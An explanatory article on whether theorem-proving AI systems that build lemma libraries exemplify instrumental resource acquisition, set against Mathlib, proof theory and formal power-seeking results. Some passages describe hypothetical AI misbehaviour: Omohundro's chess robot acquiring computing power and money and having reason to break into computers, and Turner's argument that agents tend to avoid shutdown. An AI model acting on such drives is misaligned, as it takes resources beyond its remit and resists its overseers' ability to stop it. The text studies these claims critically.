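# Lemma libraries in theorem-proving AI as a case of instrumental resource acquisition

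## Lemma libraries and the claim about resources

A lemma library is a store of proved mathematical statements that a theorem-proving system can search and use in later proofs. People have built large libraries by hand, and some AI systems now build their own by saving what they prove on one problem for use on the next. Since the 2000s, writers on AI risk have predicted that goal-directed machines will tend to gather resources whatever their final goals, because resources help with almost any goal. A theorem prover that accumulates lemmas might be a small, easily inspected instance of this pattern, or it might only look like one.

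### Proof assistants, kernels and lemmas

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs step by step. People or AI systems write the proofs as code. The most widely used proof assistant is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013; Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Mizar are older. The user states a theorem in the assistant's formal language and supplies a proof, usually by calling tactics, which are small programs that each carry out part of the reasoning, such as rearranging an equation or splitting a claim into cases.

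Tactics can be complicated, and complicated programs have bugs. Trust in the result depends on the kernel, a small core that accepts or rejects each finished proof. Every tactic has to output a full proof in a very plain formal language for the kernel to check. According to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten the soundness of the system. Rocq divides the work in the same way. Because the plain language is public, anyone can write an independent checker for it. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, a public comparison of such checkers, runs each of them on the whole of Lean's main library, which is 112 million lines in exported form. The fastest one listed accepts it in 63 seconds. Hundreds of contributors needed most of a decade to write those proofs, so nearly all the work lies in finding proofs rather than checking them.

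A lemma is a proved statement that serves as a step towards another proof. The home page of Lean carries a short example. Its target (the theorem someone has asked for) is Euclid's result that the primes never run out: for every number n there is a prime larger than n. The author of the file first proves three lemmas:

- every number larger than 1 has a prime factor;
- n!, the product of all the numbers from 1 to n, is always positive;
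- every number from 1 to n divides n!.

The proof of the target then takes a few lines. Since n! is positive, n! + 1 is larger than 1, so it has a prime factor p. Suppose p were no larger than n. Then p would divide n!, and it would also divide the difference between n! + 1 and n!, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so p must be larger than n.

While Euclid's theorem is still unproved, each of the three statements is a subgoal, something to prove because the current target needs it. After that, they differ in how useful they are. Number theorists constantly need the existence of prime factors, for example to show that every number is a product of primes. The positivity of n! is a minor fact that is convenient in many proofs. The proof also establishes that n! + 1 exceeds 1, but this fact has no name in the file, presumably because nobody would look for it.

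The same page has a second proof of nearly the same theorem that uses Lean's library. It doesn't have to define primes or n!, or prove a lemma about prime factors. It can begin by letting p be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1 because the library already has a function that returns smallest factors and the basic facts about it.

### Mathlib

That library is Mathlib. *What is the point of computers?* (2021) traces it to a 2017 conference in Cambridge, where Lean's users decided to move most of the mathematics out of the program's core. At first it held little beyond groups, rings, topological spaces and the rational numbers; the real numbers came later. By August 2025 it had reached 1.9 million lines (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, *Growing Mathlib*, 2025). *Introduction to Mathlib*, a set of slides by Rothgang, from the same group, gives its contents as 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions,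 many of them generated automatically, from 770 contributors.

Later proofs build directly on earlier ones. A user imports the definitions and theorems that a proof requires and cites them by name, and the kernel does not require them to be proved again. Baanen and colleagues list research results that people have formalised on top of Mathlib, including Smale's theorem that a sphere can be turned inside out without creasing and recent work in combinatorics by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao. In June 2025 a workshop in New York finished a Lean proof of the prime number theorem, an old result that describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the gain lies in the lemmas that participants added along the way, which later researchers can use indefinitely, so that Lean becomes easier and faster the more people use it.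 The foundation helps fund Lean's development, and it offers no measurement of this increase in ease and speed.

Two policies make Mathlib's lemmas more useful than a collection of old proofs would be. The first is unity. *The Lean Mathematical Library* (mathlib Community, 2019) describes the project as a single unified library, which matters because a lemma about one definition of a group is awkward to use with another. The second is to do things "in the correct generality", so a contributor who needs a fact about adding integers should prove it, where possible, for every structure in which addition behaves the same way. One of Mathlib's automatic code checks flags assumptions that a proof never uses, and deleting such an assumption makes the theorem more general without further proof work. Mathlib's contributors thus deliberately practise accumulation, which means keeping or generalising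 lemmas beyond what the current target needs.

Most of the paper by Baanen and colleagues is about the problems that come with a library's size. Contributors rename and reorganise theorems so often that a proof written for one version may fail in the next, and maintainers keep old names alive for several months to ease the transition. A human reviewer has to approve every addition. The library takes longer to build as it grows. Even a proof that uses none of the new material can slow down, because Lean often has to work out that, say, the integers form a commutative group. It does so by searching a hierarchy of structures, and it reports failure only after searching all of it.

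### What library learning and self-play add

People decide what to keep in Mathlib, whereas in library learning a system builds a store of reusable lemmas or program parts from its own solutions. It solves a batch of problems, picks out pieces that look useful elsewhere, perhaps restates them more generally, and can then use them on the next batch. Examples are DreamCoder, which writes programs, and LEGO-Prover, which proves theorems in Isabelle. A self-play prover invents its own statements, tries to prove them and trains on the results. It may carry forward a changed neural network, with no readable list of lemmas. In both designs, the system does work whose benefit, if any, comes on a later target, and the comparison with resource gathering starts from this similarity.

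Software can also build a library under human direction. Tau Ceti, a project featured on Lean's home page, uses AI to write and review a new library on top of Mathlib. People set the project's direction through curated roadmaps, so the library's growth is deliberate on their part, not the AI's.

### The thesis about resources

The prediction comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One of these is a drive to acquire resources. The version published in a conference volume, Omohundro (2008), begins with a robot designed to care only about playing chess. It would play better on a bigger computer, so if it plans competently, it has a reason to acquire more computing power. A later version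 of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), adds that the robot would also have a reason to acquire money, which it could use to buy chess books and hire tutors.

This reasoning does not depend on chess. In a 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that space, time, free energy and matter help with almost all goals. He also said that the system's internal design is irrelevant, and mentioned theorem provers as one of the possible designs.

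Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, and a more careful wording. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's everyday example is filing a tax return. Someone who wants to write novels and someone who wants to sail round the world both file one, because failing to file brings trouble that would interfere with either plan. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because nobody would say that people have a drive to file taxes. The word suggests a felt pull, while the thesis requires only that an agent do something because it is useful for something else.

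Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom had lemma libraries in mind, and it is unclear where lemmas belong in their schemes. The abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) lists separate drives for efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In that paper, Omohundro puts the choice of theorems under efficiency and the development of new ones under creativity. The 2013 version, however, includes getting information in resource acquisition. Bostrom discusses information under cognitive enhancement and reserves resource acquisition for things like matter and energy. These classifications reflect a real difference. Computing time is a rival resource, meaning that one user can have it only if another goes without, whereas any number of provers can use copies of a lemma at once. Calling a lemma library a case of resource acquisition therefore uses "resource"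 broadly, to mean anything an agent can hold and draw on in pursuit of many goals.

Omohundro did address stored theorems directly in one place. In a lecture at Stanford, *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he pointed out that a program can save time by storing answers it would otherwise recompute, and asked how a rational system should divide a limited budget among such uses. Suppose two programs share a fixed amount of memory S. If they receive amounts s₁ and s₂ and then take times T₁(s₁) and T₂(s₂) to run, the system wants to make T₁(s₁) + T₂(s₂) as small as possible while s₁ + s₂ = S. At the best split (if both programs get some memory) the two rates of improvement are equal:

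T₁′(s₁) = T₂′(s₂)

If one program would gain more than another from a little extra memory, moving memory to it would shorten the total time. Omohundro called the general rule that such marginal gains should be equal the resource balance principle. He listed among its applications deciding which theorems to store and how much effort to spend proving them. For a prover, the principle means that the last minute spent adding lemmas to the library should bring the same expected benefit as the last minute spent on the target theorem.

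So the thesis does not predict that a rational prover would hoard every lemma it could. Bostrom similarly notes that in the standard formal model, information never has negative value, but it has zero value if it will never change a decision, and an agent may prefer to know less once learning and storage use up resources. Bostrom expects much less restraint with physical resources, at least from a superintelligence that has mature technology and no rivals. Acquiring more would take it little effort, and less over time, so for an extremely wide range of final goals it would have reason to continue without limit, even if the returns declined steeply. Even an agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources forever to recheck the count, if doing so had no relevant downside. Bostrom adds that agents that can't acquire resources so easily may often find that gathering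 more is not worthwhile.

### Four premises

The claim that lemma libraries are a case of this pattern can now be broken into four premises:

1. A proved lemma helps a prover.
2. It helps with many different targets.
3. Systems gather more lemmas than the current target needs.
4. They do so because lemmas are useful, and not because a programmer ordered it.

Each could fail while the others held. Everything a lemma states already follows from the axioms, so it can help only by saving effort, and a library that takes longer to search than its lemmas would take to prove again saves none. A lemma can also be indispensable to one proof and useless everywhere else, as the unnamed fact about n! + 1 nearly is. Evidence that lemmas help with many targets therefore has to show reuse, meaning that a stored lemma is used in the proof of a second, different target. A large library whose lemmas are each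 used only once does not count. A system that breaks a hard target into a thousand subgoals and proves them all has accumulated nothing unless it keeps or generalises some of the results for later use.

The premise about reasons is different because a record of what a system stored does not establish why the system stored it. A programmer can write a loop that saves every finished proof to a file. The file will grow, and later proofs may draw on it, but the loop would keep saving proofs even if the lemmas were useless. A counterpart to Bostrom's tax example is an employee whose employer deducts tax from each month's pay. The payment is no evidence of what the employee was trying to do.

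A separate claim is that gathering lemmas is harmless in a closed domain, a setting that confines a system's actions, goals, knowledge and effects to one subject, here formal mathematics. This claim does not depend on the four premises, which could all be true of a system that was not confined in this way. The definition covers more than goals because a goal within one subject can still give a system reason to act outside it. The chess robot, for example, had reason to break into computers even though its goal lay entirely within chess.

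## How a proved lemma helps a prover with limited time

Adding a proved lemma to the axioms doesn't change which statements can be proved from them. For example, the first lemma in the proof of Euclid's theorem is that every number larger than 1 has a prime factor. A prover could treat this lemma as an extra axiom, but replacing each use of it in a later proof with the lemma's own proof would give a proof from the original axioms alone. A prover with unlimited time and memory therefore gains nothing from the extra axiom.

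Real provers still add proved lemmas as axioms. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a system that breaks a target into a tree of lemmas. After proving a lemma, the system shows its language model the statement as an axiom, without the proof. If premise 1 is true, the saving must come from either a shorter finished proof or a shorter search for one.

### What happens to a proof without its lemmas

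Logicians studied the pasting operation long before computers could carry it out. In 1935 the German logician Gerhard Gentzen published a formal system in which lemmas enter a proof through a single rule, the cut rule. Write Γ ⊢ A for "A follows from the assumptions Γ". The rule is then:

from Γ ⊢ A and Δ, A ⊢ C, conclude Γ, Δ ⊢ C

In the cut rule, A is the lemma. One derivation proves A, another uses it to reach C, and A drops out of the conclusion. By Gentzen's cut-elimination theorem, a mechanical procedure can turn any proof in the system into one that never uses this rule.

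A proof can become much longer when it cannot reuse lemmas. Let Lₙ be the statement that for every number x there is a number x + 2ⁿ. L₀ holds because one can add 1 to any number. To get from Lₙ to Lₙ₊₁, apply Lₙ to x and then to the result, since (x + 2ⁿ) + 2ⁿ = x + 2ⁿ⁺¹. Thirty of these steps prove L₃₀. A prover that has to paste in the proof of Lₙ each time it uses Lₙ doubles the length at every step, and its proof of L₃₀ adds 1 more than a billion times. Pudlak (1998) describes the general effect in *The Lengths of Proofs*, explaining that a proof in the form of a tree can use each line only once and that converting an ordinary proof to that form makes it exponentially longer.

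Cut elimination can lengthen a proof far more than exponentially. Statman, in *Lower bounds on Herbrand's theorem* (1979), and Orevkov, in *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (1979), showed that the increase has no elementary bound, so no fixed number of stacked exponentials covers every case. Orevkov's formulas extend the doubling example. One can read the k-th formula as the claim that a certain number exists, namely the one you get by starting from 1 and replacing v with 2ᵛ a total of k times. The first four of these numbers are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth has nearly 20,000 digits. As Moser and Zach explain in *The Epsilon Calculus and Herbrand Complexity*, the length of proofs of these formulas with lemmas is proportional to k, while the length of lemma-free proofs grows hyper-exponentially.

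In *Don't eliminate cut*, the philosopher George Boolos (1984) turned this into an argument about what "dispensable" means. He gave an inference that can be derived in a few pages using a handful of lemmas. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, recounts that nobody could write down a lemma-free derivation of the same inference in the physical universe, let alone check one.

Boolos's better-known paper, *A Curious Inference* (1987), is weaker evidence about lemmas than it looks. In its example, as set out in Ketland's *Some more curious inferences* (2005), the premises define a very fast-growing function f and a set D that contains 1 and the successor of each of its members. The conclusion is that D contains f(5, 5). In ordinary first-order logic, a derivation has to count up to that number, and Boolos estimated that it would need at least f(4, 4) symbols, which Ketland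 notes elsewhere is a tower of 2s 65,536 storeys high. There is a proof of less than a page in second-order logic, which allows general statements about sets of numbers as well as numbers, so most of the saving comes from the richer language. Lemmas still help to organise the short proof, and *Boolos Curious Inference*, a version for Isabelle, divides it into fourteen of them.

### How much lemmas shorten ordinary proofs

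Logicians constructed all these examples to be extreme. Aryal measured how far everyday proofs resemble them by looking at intermediate claims inside single proofs in Mathlib. If a claim has a proof of size p and the rest of the argument uses it u times, naming the claim makes the whole shorter only when

(u − 1) · p > u + 1

A claim with one use never passes this test, and 74% of the claims that Aryal found in Mathlib have exactly one use. Such claims may make a proof easier to write, but they don't shorten it. Sharing repeated steps could halve the length of at most 2.3% of the proofs in any collection that Aryal examined.

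These figures cover claims inside a single proof, where no other proof can cite them. Named theorems are reused more often, and *Lean Census* (2026) classes only 29% of Mathlib's as single-use. The savings also multiply when lemmas rest on other lemmas. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long each item in Mathlib would be if one recursively replaced every reference with what it refers to. A typical item has about 50 to 120 tokens as written, however many layers lie beneath it. Its expanded length roughly doubles with each layer, and the longest expansion reaches about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. The calculation shows how much writing Mathlib's references save, but it isn't a lower bound of the kind that Statman proved, because it expands definitions as well as lemmas and a shorter lemma-free proof might exist.

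Logic alone does not guarantee such savings. Aksenov and colleagues compare lemmas to the names "ten", "hundred" and "thousand", which replace long rows of tally marks. They prove that a few names shorten expressions exponentially when the order of the symbols doesn't matter. When order matters, even a fairly large set of names cannot shorten every expression by more than a constant factor. Measurements of Mathlib fit the exponential case, and Aksenov and colleagues take this as a sign that the mathematics people care about is unusually compressible. A prover working on arbitrary true statements might benefit much less from its lemmas.

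### What lemmas do to the search

A short proof can still be hard to find, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) gives a reason to expect that short proofs are often easy to find: in a stack of nested abstractions, each layer can be small, and so efficient to find, even if the whole is exponentially long when expanded. However, lemmas also give a prover more to choose from. In a proof without cuts (steps that use lemmas), every formula is a piece of the target, apart from the terms substituted into it, whereas with lemmas any statement could turn out to be the right next step.

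As a toy example, suppose a prover has 10 possible moves at every step, the only proof of its target takes 8 steps, and it tries sequences blindly. There are 10⁸ possible paths. Now suppose a lemma replaces 4 of those steps with one. The proof then takes 5 steps with 11 possible moves at each, counting the lemma as a move, which makes 11⁵ = 161,051 paths. Proving the lemma adds 10⁴ paths, for a total of 171,051, about 1/585 of the original number.

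This gain comes from a single use of the lemma. *Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives a general version. If a proof has m parts and a language model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others, it needs on the order of p⁻ᵐ attempts to get them all right at once. With lemmas it needs about p⁻ˢ, where s is the number of parts in the largest piece it still has to prove in one go, so equal pieces are best. The saving is guaranteed only when p is below some threshold, because on an easy target splitting can add more work than it saves. *LEVER* (2026) describes a prover that uses this kind of calculation. It predicts how much effort each subgoal will take and rejects a split whose parts would together take more than the original goal. On one problem from the 1972 Putnam competition, it discarded its first plan before working on any part of it and succeeded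 with a less demanding one.

The toy calculation assumes that someone tells the prover which lemma to prove. If the prover has to guess, and spends 171,051 tries on each candidate, it loses its advantage by the 585th guess. The need to guess also affects how useful a *stored* lemma is. On a second target that needs the same lemma, a prover with a library needs 161,051 tries. A prover that kept nothing, but would immediately think of the lemma again, needs 171,051, only about 6% more. One that would never think of it needs 10⁸. The results of Statman and Orevkov are about using lemmas, which a prover without a library can also do by proving them as subgoals and then discarding them. A library saves the prover from having to find and prove the lemma again, and whether that is worth the effort depends on how many later targets need the lemma.

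A library can also make the search longer. With 1,000 useless lemmas added, the toy prover has 1,011 moves at each of 5 steps. That makes 1,011⁵ paths, or about 10¹⁵, which is ten million times as many as with no library. The library still helps slightly with 28 useless lemmas, but with 29 the prover is slightly worse off than without a library.

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong et al., 2020) gives the general rule that the difficulty of a search is roughly its breadth raised to the power of its depth, and that a library reduces depth but increases breadth. In one example, the system used its library to find a sorting program with five function calls in under ten minutes. The same program has 32 calls when written with only the system's initial functions, and the paper estimates that blind search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

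So a library helps little unless the prover has some way of choosing from it. If a search tool offers the toy prover only 5 lemmas at each step, always including the right one, the number of paths falls from 10¹⁵ to 15⁵ = 759,375. Even a crude policy shortens the search. A prover could run a separate search for each of its 1,001 lemmas, with only that lemma available, and would need about 161 million tries at worst and half that on average. This policy works only because the proof in the example needs a single lemma.

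*Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that, with a better tool for finding relevant facts in Mathlib, a prover solved one problem for $3.24 instead of $10.82 and another for $2.85 instead of $9.37. These are individual successes, not averages, but they suggest that retrieval can matter as much as what the library contains. Tests of LEGO-Prover and its successors give more direct evidence than this arithmetic of how often a large library harms a real prover.

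### Lemmas beside money, energy and computing time

A proved lemma can save a prover with limited time a lot of work, but it is an odd resource compared with the ones Omohundro and Bostrom mostly had in mind.

| Resource | Does using it consume it? | Can many users have it at once? | Does it keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes, for the spender | No | Yes, though inflation erodes it |
| Energy | Yes | No | Only in storage, with losses |
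| Computing time | Yes | No | No, an idle hour is lost |
| A proved lemma | No | Yes | The theorem does, but its code may need repair |

The largest difference is that money, energy and computing time are rival, meaning that one agent's use leaves less for others, while a lemma is not. A lemma's owner can keep it secret, but using it doesn't stop others from using it too. Two provers with different libraries would both gain by exchanging them, whereas a prover that gives another a kilowatt-hour loses it. Much of the worry about resource acquisition is that an agent that takes energy or matter leaves less for people. Gathering lemmas deprives others only of the computing time and storage it uses.

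Someone has to prove a lemma, store it and find it again each time it is relevant. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so each lemma it is given leaves less room for other text. A lemma is like an investment, because computing time spent on it now can save computing time later. The toy prover spent 10⁴ tries on its lemma and could save nearly 10⁸ on a later target. Unlike money, which can buy almost anything, a lemma helps only in proofs where it is relevant.

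Unlike money, which can lose value, a proved lemma stays valid, but the file that stores it can stop working when the library it depends on changes. When Aryal compiled several collections of AI-written proofs with a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 20% of the theorems in a sphere-packing formalisation and 67% of those in a set of Olympiad solutions no longer compiled. The theorems were still true, but names and lemmas in the underlying library had changed. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) explains one way this happens. To check a statement, the kernel may have to unfold a definition into earlier definitions, through as many as 60 levels, and a change at any level can break the definitions and proofs that depend on it. To keep using old lemmas, a prover has to either repair them from time to time or stay with an old version of the library.

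### Whether something redundant can be a resource

A good lemma can help a prover prove more theorems before a deadline, even though it only repeats part of what the axioms already imply. A faster computer can help in the same way, and it doesn't add any theorems to those the prover could reach with unlimited time either. If a lemma didn't count as a resource for that reason, computing power wouldn't count either, yet a bigger computer was the first thing that Omohundro's chess robot had reason to acquire.

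Pudlak makes the corresponding distinction between a theorem having a proof and having a feasible proof, one that a person can write down or a computer can check. Ketland uses this distinction against nominalists, philosophers who deny that numbers exist. For example, if 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, at least two share a house. With a little mathematics the proof takes a few lines, but in pure logic, without mentioning numbers, the shortest derivation probably has more than 10⁸ symbols. Ketland argues that such derivations are impossible in practice, and so cannot explain how anyone knows the conclusion.

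The figure of 10⁸ also shows that what is feasible depends on the machine. A hundred million symbols was a lot in 2005, but a fast checker now gets through all of Mathlib, which is longer than that, in about a minute. Faster computers could therefore somewhat reduce the need for lemmas in checking proofs. They help less with search. In the toy example, a computer ten times as fast lets the blind prover search only one step further, whereas the lemma removed three steps.

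There is a subtler version of the objection, that a lemma carries no information because its truth was settled by the axioms all along. This is right for a reasoner that already knows every consequence of what it believes, and no actual prover is like that. Baba and colleagues treat lemmas partly as experiments. Someone who wants to show that n² + an is even for every odd a might first prove it for a = 1 and a = 3, and notice from these cases that factoring the expression helps. They model this with a prover that is unsure which strategy will work. Let H be its uncertainty about the strategy (the entropy, in natural units), I the information that the lemmas supply about it, and r the lowest chance of success under any strategy. The expected chance that the next attempt succeeds is then at least

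r · e^(−H + I)

With eight equally likely strategies and no lemmas, this bound is r/8. If proving a few special cases rules out half of the strategies, the bound rises to r/4. The finished proof may never cite those special cases, so counting citations would miss the help they gave.

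## When gathering lemmas pays, whatever the target

Suppose a prover needs a fact about the integers. It can prove only that fact, or it can use 3 more units of computing time to prove the fact in the general form that Mathlib's contributors would use. The general form is no more useful for the current target, but it saves 2 units on each later target that can use it. Proving the general form therefore loses 1 unit overall if one such target comes along, and saves 1 unit overall if two do.

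This assumes that every later target can use the lemma and that finding it costs nothing. Suppose instead that only half of later targets can use it, and that searching the library costs 0.1 units on every target, whether or not the lemma turns out to be useful. The average gain per later target is then half of 2, minus 0.1, which is 0.9. Three later targets return 2.7 units, still less than the 3 spent, and four return 3.6. In general, the extra work pays when

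n(qs − r) > c

where

- n is the number of later targets the prover will face;
- q is the share of them that can use the lemma;
- s is the saving on each target that uses it;
- r is the cost per target of searching the library for it;
- c is the extra cost of stating and proving the lemma in general form.

If qs is smaller than r, each later target adds to the loss, so no number of them is enough. In the example this happens when fewer than one target in twenty can use the lemma. Storing a lemma that the prover has already proved for its current target takes almost no extra work, so c is close to zero and the test is just whether qs exceeds r. Keeping a lemma can therefore easily be worthwhile even when generalising it is not.

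The number of later targets, n, is seldom known in advance, but its expected value can be used instead. If the chance of getting another target after each one is always p, that expected value is p/(1 − p). In the example, generalising is worthwhile only if p is above 10/13, or about 77%. If a prover will never get another target, n is zero and generalising for later use is wasted effort.

This condition is about one prover that faces many targets, while Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is about many agents with different final goals. If a prover's only final goal is to prove the current target, it has no reason to generalise a lemma for later, even if the result would help many other provers. If its final goal is to prove as many targets as possible, a lemma that helps with many of them has been shown to be useful for only that one goal. To count as convergent, lemmas would have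 to be worth gathering for provers with very different workloads. Several writers have tried to define "useful for most goals" precisely without listing the goals, and their definitions give different answers for lemmas.

### Lemmas as larger sets of feasible actions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) defines resources by what they allow an agent to do. Its model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent distributes its resources among the regions and takes an action in each, and the actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it puts there. The model also covers techniques, which aren't physical but which an agent can represent as resources that unlock new actions. Lemmas fit this description well, since citing a lemma is a single action that a prover can't take until it has the lemma.

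The theorems are about a region whose condition the agent doesn't care about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for such a region a cheap lunch if it gives back all the resources it borrows and produces at least one new one. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to make them. If a cheap lunch needs only resources that some optimal plan leaves idle, then at least one optimal plan gathers resources from the region. If the new resources also let the agent reach a better outcome than it could without them, then *every* optimal plan gathers resources there. This still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the loss there.

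For a prover whose targets are all about primes, the region might be the theory of binomial coefficients. Whether proving a lemma there is a cheap lunch depends on whether the resource is computing time or the computer itself. The prover can't recover the hours it uses, so the lemma is not a cheap lunch if hours are the resource. If the resource is the computer, the prover still has it at the end, along with the lemma, so the lemma is a cheap lunch whenever the computer would otherwise have been idle. The stronger theorem also applies only if there is a deadline, because with unlimited time the lemma would not make any better outcome possible.

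The paper's example is a universe made of bits. The agent gains a unit of energy each time it permanently scrambles a bit, and spends a unit to turn a 0 into a 1 where it wants 1s. As long as enough 0s remain for it to change elsewhere, it scrambles all the bits, or all but one, in any region it doesn't care about. But a prover that takes a lemma from the theory of binomial coefficients leaves the theory unchanged, so the theorems can apply to lemmas without the destruction that makes the bit example worrying.

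The model's assumption that resources are never detrimental clearly fails for provers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that resources can only add to an agent's freedom of action. This holds for an agent that always finds the best plan without using any time or computation, but the toy prover of the previous section became slower as useless lemmas filled its library. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that no practical algorithm can find the best plan this way, and they suggest that a version of the model for agents with limited computing might reveal further convergent goals. One of their candidates is information about logical truths that are hard to compute. A proved lemma is information of this kind, so their paper leaves the case of lemmas open.

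The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general objection in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He points out that how much the agent cares about each region is an input to the model, and that human designers would presumably choose it. Theorems that assume nothing about the designers show at most that designers should use some judgement. With provers we can assume more, because people choose the targets and anyone can look at them.

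### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replace the set of feasible actions with a number. Their agent moves among finitely many states, each of which carries a reward. The power of a state s is roughly how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

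Here E is the average over reward functions, and V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent has no control over it. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate γ, which is between 0 and 1. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

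These figures depend on the distribution of rewards, so Turner and colleagues define "most" goals another way. They take a reward function, shuffle which states get which rewards, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. Suppose a prover has one day left. If it starts on a theorem at once, it can finish either A or B. If it builds a library first, it can no longer finish A or B, but it can finish one of C, D and E, which are otherwise out of reach. If one theorem is worth 1 and the rest nothing, there are five ways to assign the 1. Three favour building the library and two favour starting at once.

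The theorem behind this count requires a symmetry. The options that follow one action must contain a copy of the options that follow the other, so that swapping states in pairs moves the smaller set inside the larger. In the example, swapping A with C and B with D does this. For any reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions then favour the library as favour starting at once.

Actual targets do not have this symmetry. If nine users in ten want A or B, building the library is wrong nine times in ten, whatever the count of permutations. Nearly all statements that can be written in Lean interest nobody, and shuffling would give the value of the prime number theorem to one of those as readily as to a result that mathematicians want. The lack of symmetry can also favor a library, because people's targets cluster in certain areas and share a lot of structure. A lemma about primes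 or commutative groups may have a much higher q than it would if users chose statements at random. The usefulness of a lemma therefore depends on facts about mathematics and its users that cannot be learned by counting permutations.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives an example in which counting states leads to an odd result. Turner and colleagues argue that agents will tend to avoid shutdown because it is a single state with no way out, while staying on leaves many states open. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most permutations favour entering it. A defender of the theorem can accept this, in which case designers have an easy way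 to keep agents out of trouble. Or the defender can say that a sensible agent would regard all these states as much the same, but then counting states is not a good guide to behaviour.

Dreamland has a counterpart in theorem proving. Suppose one lemma lets a prover settle a billion sums like 48,127 + 9,306 = 57,433 that it could not settle before, and another brings ten research problems within reach. If each sum counts as a separate goal, the first lemma is better.

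### The power of a library

The remedy is to say which targets count and how much. The power of a library can be defined as the average chance of proving a target drawn from a stated distribution within a fixed budget:

Power(L) = Σ D(T) · p(T, L, B)

The sum runs over all targets T. D(T) is the probability that the prover gets T as its target, and p(T, L, B) is the probability that the prover, with library L, proves T within budget B. Being able to prove a billion arithmetic sums therefore adds very little to the total unless people are likely to ask for them.

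Suppose a prover without a library proves 30% of its targets in every area. A library about primes raises this to 50% in number theory and lowers it to 28% elsewhere, because the prover wastes time looking through irrelevant lemmas. If 60% of the targets come from number theory, the library's power is

0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.412

which compares with 0.30 for an empty library. If no targets come from number theory, the figure is 0.28, and the prover would do better to delete the library. The break-even point is one target in eleven.

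The investment condition measures computing time saved, while power measures theorems proved. A lemma that saves 2 units on a target the prover would have finished with 50 units to spare doesn't raise the library's power. Power also leaves out the computing time spent building the library, but one can account for it by subtracting it from the budget. If adding a lemma takes c units and the prover spreads them over n later targets, each target's budget falls by c/n. Adding the lemma then makes sense if the larger library has more power at budget B − c/n than the existing one has at budget B.

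The definition also drops the assumption that the agent behaves optimally, which Turner and colleagues build into V*. A lemma mostly saves a real prover search, but an optimal prover would write down a shortest proof without searching, so a lemma could save it only some writing. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results beyond optimal agents to a wide range of "retargetable" decision procedures, which someone can point at different goals by changing a parameter. Theorem provers are easy to retarget, since the user only has to type in another statement. However, the extension still relies on counting permutations of goals, so it doesn't make real targets any more symmetric.

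### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works in a more general setting, with an agent that moves through a finite decision tree and cares only about the final outcome. The agent's goals are random in a loose sense. No outcome is more likely than another to be the one it favours, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and it is practically certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes. A position gives an agent more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of convergence:

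| Strength | What a random agent does | A lemma qualifies if |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | It is at least as likely to choose the option as the alternative | The lemma is free and the prover can ignore it at no cost |
| Strict | It is more likely to choose the option than the alternative | The free lemma also makes possible some lottery that was out of reach |
| Absolute | It chooses the option with probability 1 | The lemma improves the prover's prospects whatever outcome it wants |

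The weak case rests on the same reasoning Tarsney gives for information generally. An agent that has learned something can still act as if it had not, so free information never removes a lottery from its range. Absolute convergence is much harder, because the new position must extend the old range of lotteries in every direction. A lemma about primes does not do this for an agent that wants a theorem in geometry. Money, energy and computing time come closer, although Tarsney warns that treating them as useful for every end involves a good deal of idealisation. So even a free lemma is a weaker candidate for a convergent goal than an extra hour of computing time.

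Most choices involve some trade-off. A prover that spends 3 units on a lemma gains some targets but may lose others that it no longer has time for. If it does lose some, neither its old range of lotteries nor its new one contains the other. Tarsney tries to handle such cases by allowing outcomes to be relabelled, much as Turner and colleagues do. A position is weakly convergent if its range contains a relabelled copy of another's, and strictly convergent if the copy lies inside the range without touching its edge.

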